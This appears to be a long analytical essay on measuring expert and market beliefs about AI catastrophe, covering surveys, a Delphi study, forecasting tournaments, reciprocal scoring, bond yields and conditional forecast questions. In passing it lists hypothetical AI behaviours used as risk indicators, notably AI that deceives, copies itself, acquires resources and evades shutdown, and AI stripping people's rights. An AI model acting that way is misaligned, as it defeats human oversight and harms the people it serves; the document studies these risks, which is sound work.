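A team at University College London avoided this by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. The survey had 4,260 respondents, who answered in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025). About 54% of them thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks greater.

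The London and AI Impacts results are compatible, although RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by the London team, presents the London result as a very different story from the usual one. A researcher who thinks extinction 5% likely and a flood of false information certain may well name false information as her main worry. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey shows what researchers worry about, and its organizers do not claim that the answers predict anything. Its response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, and the team excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

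People can also mistake support for a slowdown for an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may want a slowdown because so much is at stake, while someone who gives it 20% may oppose one for fear that less careful developers would take the lead. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The majority that Sandle reports could reflect a change of mind since then, or a difference in the sample or the question.

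In every AI Impacts survey since 2016 for which the organization has reported the figure, the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. By this measure, unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners long before the result that Sandle presents as a sign of that spread.

### The Delphi study of 2026

In each round of the Delphi method, participants anonymously give ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. This gives them a chance to notice mistakes and hear good arguments, which a one-time questionnaire does not. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest. Reading the reasons also removes disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

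Saeri and colleagues surveyed their 272 specialists in three such rounds in late 2025. The specialists included AI researchers, policy advisors, technologists and governance specialists, according to MIT Sloan. For each of 24 risks, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030.

The panel judged "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" the risk most likely to cause a catastrophe. This category includes systems that can deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, the system's own aims or a malfunction. If organizations add no new safeguards, the panel's mean probability of such a catastrophe is 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The mean for competition between developers or states was 16.6%. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the panel put all 24 risks above 5%.

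The interval around 21.5% describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion. It does not give the range in which the true risk probably lies, or the range of the specialists' answers. If 100 people had rated this risk, an interval of that width would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Recruiting more specialists would narrow the interval even if they disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their 2023 survey, where a larger sample narrowed the interval even though respondents were no closer to agreement.

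The 21.5% is also hard to interpret because a million deaths and $100 billion in losses both count as catastrophic. The scale also weighs lives against money inconsistently. The middle level pairs 1 to 99 casualties with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or roughly $1 million per casualty. At the threshold for catastrophe, the ratio is $100,000 per death, so financial losses reach the top level comparatively easily. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because the level below catastrophe stops at $10 billion.

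Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify, and may have imagined different ways it could happen. They treat 10% as a convenient reference level and note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below it. The finding that 18 risks reached 10% is therefore less reliable than the finding that the panel considered all 24 serious.

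Taken together, the panel's figures look high. If each of the 24 catastrophes could happen only when every likelier one did, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be 21.5%. If they were independent, it would be at least 89%. Even the lower figure is equivalent to a constant rate of 4.8% a year, compared with about 4% a year for the LEAP panel's 62% by 2050, although LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths. Part of the difference may come from the intangible harms that Saeri and colleagues included and from their assumption of no new safeguards. People willing to rate AI risks three times are also probably more worried about them than most of their colleagues, and three rounds of discussion can correct misunderstandings but not this selection bias.

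### When the choice of specialists decides the answer

Survey results can depend on which group is asked, even when the questions are the same. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Which conference someone attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. Those at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain about when it would arrive.

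The contrast is larger for catastrophe. In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk met at the Summit on Existential Security, where 59 of them agreed to share their survey answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the median among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. The difference in deadlines explains little of this gap, since 2100 is sooner than the 100-year limit in one version of AI Impacts' question. News since 2023 may explain some of it, but the two groups were very different to begin with. One critic objected that the organizers chose attendees partly for their agreement with a set of ideas and had them read memos by prominent members of the community before the poll.

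The higher figure has two possible explanations. People who study the risk closely may learn good reasons for concern, in which case their 25% deserves extra weight. Or people who are already concerned may be more likely to study it. This selection effect can be large. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 young researchers put the risk at 5% and 100 put it at 25%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field will have 9 people at 5% and 20 people at 25%. Its median will be 25%, even though nobody's estimate has changed.

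Self-selection can also work in the other direction. People who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it, which would leave them underrepresented at machine learning conferences. The general researchers' 5% is therefore not a neutral baseline for judging the safety specialists' estimates. To separate learning from self-selection, someone would have to ask researchers for their estimates before they choose a specialty and again several years later.

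## Tournaments, forecasting panels and market prices

People surveyed about AI lose nothing by giving a careless number. Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy and can recruit generalists who did not choose their careers because of their views on AI. Investors have more at stake because they lose their own money if they misjudge the future. The prospect of extinction weakens both incentives, since nobody could collect a prize or a profit afterward.

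### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war. The tournament had 59 questions and four stages.

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters and specialists discussed the questions in separate teams.
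3. The organizers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other.
4. Members of each merged team read another team's arguments and made their final forecasts.

The organizers rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon resolve, and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports these medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

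| Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people alive, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people alive, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high.

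The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074% versus 0.38%). Their medians imply that about one in six AI catastrophes on that scale would end in extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants may have seen AI as more lethal because it could hunt down survivors.

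Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, even though the superforecasters' estimates were low.

### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for forecasting questions that nobody can settle for decades, or ever. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups that work independently. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to research the question well, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

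Their model shows when this works. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight a, and about winning the prize, with weight b, and that the penalty for missing either target grows with the square of the distance. Her best answer is then

(a × E + b × M) / (a + b),

where E is her own estimate and M is the answer she expects from the others. If E and M are equal, she reports what she believes. But suppose she puts a risk at 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should then report (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4 = 4%. The method works best when people expect others to reach the same conclusions as they do, which few people expect about AI risk.

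Forecasters might also settle on an answer that takes little effort. In an example from the paper, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win only if they all agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. If two of them have settled on one of these answers, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the serious modeling, they can win only by all saying 500 million. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting people with strong records.

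Researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for a prize based on what happened, another competed for a prize based on a superforecaster panel's forecasts (reciprocal scoring), and the third knew that nobody would score them. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real events.

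The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to work as hard as ordinary scoring does. But reciprocal scoring cannot replace checking forecasts against outcomes. If both groups share a mistaken belief about AI, a forecaster who sees the mistake and reports her real view will score worse than those who hold the belief. The experiment also used questions whose answers were only a few weeks away, so it gives little evidence about forecasts for 2100.

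The XPT used a different version, in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Participants therefore had no reason to distort their own forecasts, but for distant dates they also earned nothing directly for being accurate.

In both groups, the participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of extinction. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. If skill at predicting people carries over to predicting events, this favors the low estimates. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. And when people assume that others share their views, their scores depend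 on how common those views are, not on whether they are correct.

### Why months of debate changed few minds

Neither side moved the other much, although the organizers paid participants to be persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were. However, the first finding has a simpler explanation. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also forecast little harm by 2030 and a great deal by 2100.

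Participants described practical problems with the tournament in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over the 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, and he could not persuade colleagues who thought recent progress was hype.

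If poor discussion caused the gap, better discussion should have narrowed it. The institute tested this in a later project, which its research director describes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The project brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates hardly converged.

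The two sides agreed that powerful AI was likely. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the skeptics 90%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group also gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Very bad outcomes included extinction, but also cases where AI halves the population and greatly reduces human well-being. Even so, the answers suggest that the skeptics mostly expected the danger to come later, and were not certain that people would avoid it.

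Hadshar reports a similar result from a survey after the XPT. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The assumption seems to raise both estimates and leave most of the gap between them, but some of the apparent rise may come from a change in wording. The later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction without a specified cause, and the tournament's medians for extinction from *all* causes were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

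### Which group deserves more trust

The superforecasters' advantage is their proven record, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within two years. That record shows they can weigh evidence and avoid overconfidence, which both matter here. It is less clear that they can do so for an unprecedented technology over 78 years. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its review of the tournament, the institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

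The experts should know more about how AI might cause harm, but the tournament may have attracted an unusual group of them. About 42% of the experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement treats existential risk as a priority. Spending months debating existential risks with strangers was also a more unusual choice for an academic than for someone who forecasts as a hobby.

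Both groups may have struggled with small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had firm views. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'.

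These arguments do not justify ignoring either group, and even a small weight on the AI experts changes the combined estimate. Giving the superforecasters 80% of the weight and the experts 20% yields 0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 0.9%, which is more than twice the superforecasters' own figure.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT recorded its participants' views in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025 the same institute began LEAP, a monthly survey of a fixed panel that can show how the same people's views change. The institute chose LEAP's 339 experts from academia, industry and policy, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of the leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

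Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and on many questions they give a range as well as a middle value. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between people. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists give similar answers as groups, so the disagreement is not simply between professions.

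The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey about AGI. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

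If there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes by 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The same method converts the experts' other answers.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall probability passes 50% in the late 2050s, about three decades after the AI Futures group expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. LEAP's definition is more demanding because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Still, someone who thinks AI will take over AI research in 2027 would have to expect very slow progress afterward to share the panel's median.

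The panel's expectations have risen since 2025, though the evidence comes from a different question. In both years the institute asked participants to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months without a tournament, perhaps because events gave forecasters better evidence than the debates had. Most individual answers changed little, and 11% of participants lowered theirs by more than one level.

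Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's next wave, their median probability for an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

### A percentage that was not a probability

The first release of the LEAP paper by Murphy and colleagues presented a prediction about other people's opinions as a forecast about the world. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the difference in detail.

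Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it is not. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

Under LEAP's squared-error scoring, 35% is her best answer. Reading it as her probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by half. If she had expected the panel to vote this way and answered 23%, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 5%.

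Nobody can correct the published figure with such a formula, because nobody knows how each panelist expected the others to answer. Some also misread the question, as at least one superforecaster later admitted. The institute corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the indirect wording, arguing that it can score a forecast of a vote even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. It also pointed out that the paper's main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking people directly what they believe.

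The 2026 AGI question also refers to the panel's opinion, but its answer is the probability of a majority verdict, and the institute reports it that way. The 80% is still not the probability of AGI itself, because a majority could declare AGI too early, too late or not at all.

### What interest rates should reveal

The prices investors accept also reflect their forecasts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone.

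People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers must offer more interest to persuade anyone to lend. A simple version of the standard model is

r = ρ + γg + h.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and h is the yearly probability of extinction. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would add 16 percentage points to the real rate.

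Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues were writing. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood.

The formula also shows that interest rates are a much better guide to growth than to extinction. Even if every investor shared Hubinger's forecast of about 1% a year, the real rate would rise by only about one percentage point. If they all agreed with the XPT superforecasters, it would rise by about 0.005 points, far less than ordinary economic news moves it. A low rate is therefore evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth, but it does not show that they consider extinction unlikely.

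Some readers of the essay doubted the reasoning about extinction even in principle. People who fear a disaster may plan for the futures in which they survive, since their savings will matter only then.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates has many causes, so economists have looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined yields on US government bonds, the interest rates that buyers earn. A 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

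Yields fell around model releases, although the simple theory predicts that they should rise if releases make investors expect faster growth or greater danger. At some maturities, the average drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi classed a release as good news about AI progress if the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, moved earlier around that time. The declines were concentrated around those releases. They also compared the releases with other economic events and checked that no three releases explained the result.

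In the simple model, an average release corresponds to investors lowering their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowering their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar would be worthless to everyone.

These changes are implausibly large if they accumulate. Thirty declines of 0.098 points total 2.9 points, so investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%. At a constant rate, that implies a nearly 60% chance of extinction or unlimited abundance within 30 years. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes a similar puzzle in the original results, which implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points, from an average of about 4.25%. The effects may not accumulate, since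 Andrews and Farboodi followed yields for only a few weeks after each release.

Other theories can explain why good news about AI would lower yields.

- **Unequal gains.** If AI mostly enriches people who own shares, the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the results of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
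- **More money to invest.** Wealthy households save a large part of their income, so gains that go to them increase the demand for safe assets.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth brings in more tax, which makes government bonds less risky. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that this could make yields fall on good news.

These explanations weaken the original argument from low interest rates, because if AGI can lower the safe rate, a low rate is compatible with investors expecting AGI soon. The market's reaction to new models still suggests that investors take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, so nobody can convert the movements into a date for AGI or a probability of extinction.

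### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. The most widely cited crowd forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, which is not strictly a market because its users do not trade contracts. Longterm Wiki reports an undated Metaculus forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, compared with a median about fifty years away in 2020. These dates are much earlier than LEAP's, but Metaculus users choose to take part and the site uses its own definitions.

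Forecasts can move in opposite directions around the same release, depending on how each question defines advanced AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that around some releases the main Metaculus date for AGI moved later, while forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, moved on average toward faster progress.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance of some global catastrophe by 2100, while the XPT superforecasters gave 9%. Over the following year, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%. The institute that ran the XPT went back to a few participants in May 2023 and found that most had not changed their minds.

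Betting with real money would only partly correct errors in AGI forecasts. A trader who expects AGI to bring extinction or unlimited wealth has little use for a contract that pays when it arrives, so prices may understate the chance that it comes soon. Traders also have less incentive to correct prices when the payout is far off. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 74 years is worth less than six cents today, so correcting a small error in the price of a contract that settles in 2100 earns almost nothing.

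Traders cannot profit from correctly predicting human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out should trade near zero even if every trader thinks extinction likely, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar. A contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives is worth the same as a safe bond that pays $1 in 2100, because the bond is also useless if everyone is dead, so comparing their prices gives no information about the risk. Markets can pay out on smaller disasters, but traders may still discount the cases in which the exchange or the currency would collapse.

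The nearest substitute is a loan. Suppose a worried person receives $100 now and promises to pay back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. If she normally discounts future money at 4% a year, that $200 is worth about $135 to her today, so she should accept only if she thinks humanity has less than a 74% chance of surviving the decade. But if a bank would lend her $100 at 4%, she would do better to borrow there, whatever she thinks about extinction. The lender also takes the ordinary risk that she will be unable or unwilling to pay.

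## Forecasts that depend on what is observed first

No bet or prize can reward a correct forecast of extinction, but people can state in advance which earlier events would change their minds. In a conditional forecast, a person estimates the probability of a catastrophe both if some indicator appears and if it does not. Metaculus calls the two questions a conditional pair. The indicator might be the result of a safety test in 2028, decades before a forecast for 2100 comes due.

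### How far an indicator should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks an indicator has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and that the risk would be 30% if it did. These figures determine her estimate if it does not appear. Let p be the risk now, c the chance of the indicator, and p₁ and p₀ the risk with and without it. Then

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀,

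so p₀ is (10% − 0.2 × 30%) / 0.8, or 5%.

Her estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 20 points and an 80% chance of falling by 5. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are each 4 points, so they cancel out. They must cancel out, because if she expected to end up more worried on average, she should be more worried already. The average size of the move, in either direction, is 8 points.

A more alarming indicator can be less useful if it is unlikely to occur. Suppose another event would raise her estimate from 10% to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, her estimate would fall only to 9.5%. Averaged over both outcomes, her estimate would move by 1 percentage point.

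The formula also limits the chance of a large upward revision. An event that would multiply the estimated risk by k can have a probability of at most 1/k. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise that estimate to 1%.

Percentage points are a poor measure for low estimates, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk. An alternative is the share of a person's uncertainty that the indicator would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

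H(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The share removed is

1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p).

The forecaster's first indicator would remove about 14% of her uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, and the second would remove about 2%.

A conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect. A strict AI safety law might reduce the risk of catastrophe, yet a forecaster could reasonably estimate a higher risk if the law passes, because frightening developments may have persuaded legislators to act.

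### The search for questions that would change minds

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied these measures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the follow-up to the XPT. Long discussion in the XPT had hardly brought the two sides together. The follow-up ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

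The skeptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which AI permanently ruled a large human population would not count.

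Participants and organizers proposed about 250 indicators. The group spent about ten minutes per person on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions. The table gives median answers for some indicators, all with deadlines around 2030.

| Indicator | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Risk if it appears: concerned | Risk if it appears: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
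| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild" | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
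| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

For both the concerned participants and the skeptics, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers would remove 2.4% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and none of the median skeptic's. The question about superforecasters would remove 1.2% of the median skeptic's uncertainty. These questions have limited use as warnings, because the alignment researchers and superforecasters would themselves need some evidence before changing their minds. Six indicators, including faster economic growth and a US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed, would remove none of the median participant's uncertainty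 in either group.

The METR question did most to narrow the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2% and would barely change his or her estimate either way. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would move to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and to 19.4% if it did not. The gap between them, now 22.7 points, would therefore grow to 30.3 or shrink to 19.2. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. With a compromise figure of 22%, the expected gap is

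0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points,

which is about 1 point, or 5%, smaller than before.

Even this small narrowing depends on the pair's disagreement about whether METR will find the abilities. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can expect her own estimate to fall on average. The gap narrows only if METR doesn't find the abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried. Some concerned participants would be reassured if METR did find them, since it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

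Events before 2030 may explain so little because the two groups expect the danger at very different times. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. Several indicators together might explain more than any single one, but participants were not asked how they would revise their forecasts if two or more appeared.

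Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030. The July 2026 incident at AISI does not resolve the METR question, because that requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

AI has already progressed quickly in two areas the project asked about. The concerned group gave a 33% chance that AI would reach a specified level of forecasting skill by 2030, and the skeptics gave 19%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of the ten best AI forecasters and a team of Metaculus professionals. The concerned group gave 10%, and the skeptics 20%, to a question about AI solving novel mathematical problems, and AI has since solved a famous open problem. Even if these achievements meet the exact terms of the questions, they should change little, because the skeptics had said that their median would be 0.2%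 after a positive answer to the forecasting question and 0.12% after a positive answer to the mathematics question.

### Conditional trees

A related project that began in 2022 developed a way to find better indicators by interviewing specialists. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

1. Ask a specialist for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.
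2. Ask for an event by an early date, such as 2030, that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability.
3. Suppose that the event has happened, and ask for a further event by a later date, such as 2050. Repeat for a third date.
4. Turn the events into questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.
5. Ask other forecasters how likely each event is and how it would change their estimates, and keep the most informative questions.

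A probability tree shows how warnings could build up. Suppose someone's estimate starts at 4%. An event in the 2020s would double it to 8%, and a second event in the 2040s would then triple it to 24%. By the 1/k rule, the first event can have at most a one-in-two chance, and the second at most a one-in-three chance if the first happens. The chance of both is therefore at most one in six.

Interviews with 21 specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. The questions with 2030 deadlines were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, would remove 6.3% of the raters' uncertainty. The second, about AI systems taking away basic rights, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age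 citizens from taking part in a national election, would remove 3.6%. The most informative of the popular questions would remove 0.28%.

The popular questions were an easy standard to beat, because people choose questions on those websites for many reasons besides how informative they are about extinction. The eight raters were also all relatively skeptical about AI risk. They favored questions about concrete harm, while the specialists were more interested in advanced abilities and whether alignment had succeeded. The raters' favorite indicator has a drawback as a warning, because many people will already have died by the time it appears.

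### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked its panel to compare whole scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answers.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
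|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk of a catastrophe that large this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, but they disagreed about how much of the total risk comes from AI. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every way a disaster could happen that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial on their own.

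The experts also gave overall probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would reproduce both figures and give 4% by 2100. Someone with those views would change her estimate by an average of 3 percentage points when she learned which scenario had come true, which would remove about 8% of her uncertainty. That is more than three times the share for the concerned group's best question in 2023, though a scenario covers far more than a single event. The calculation is rough because the panel also considered a moderate scenario.

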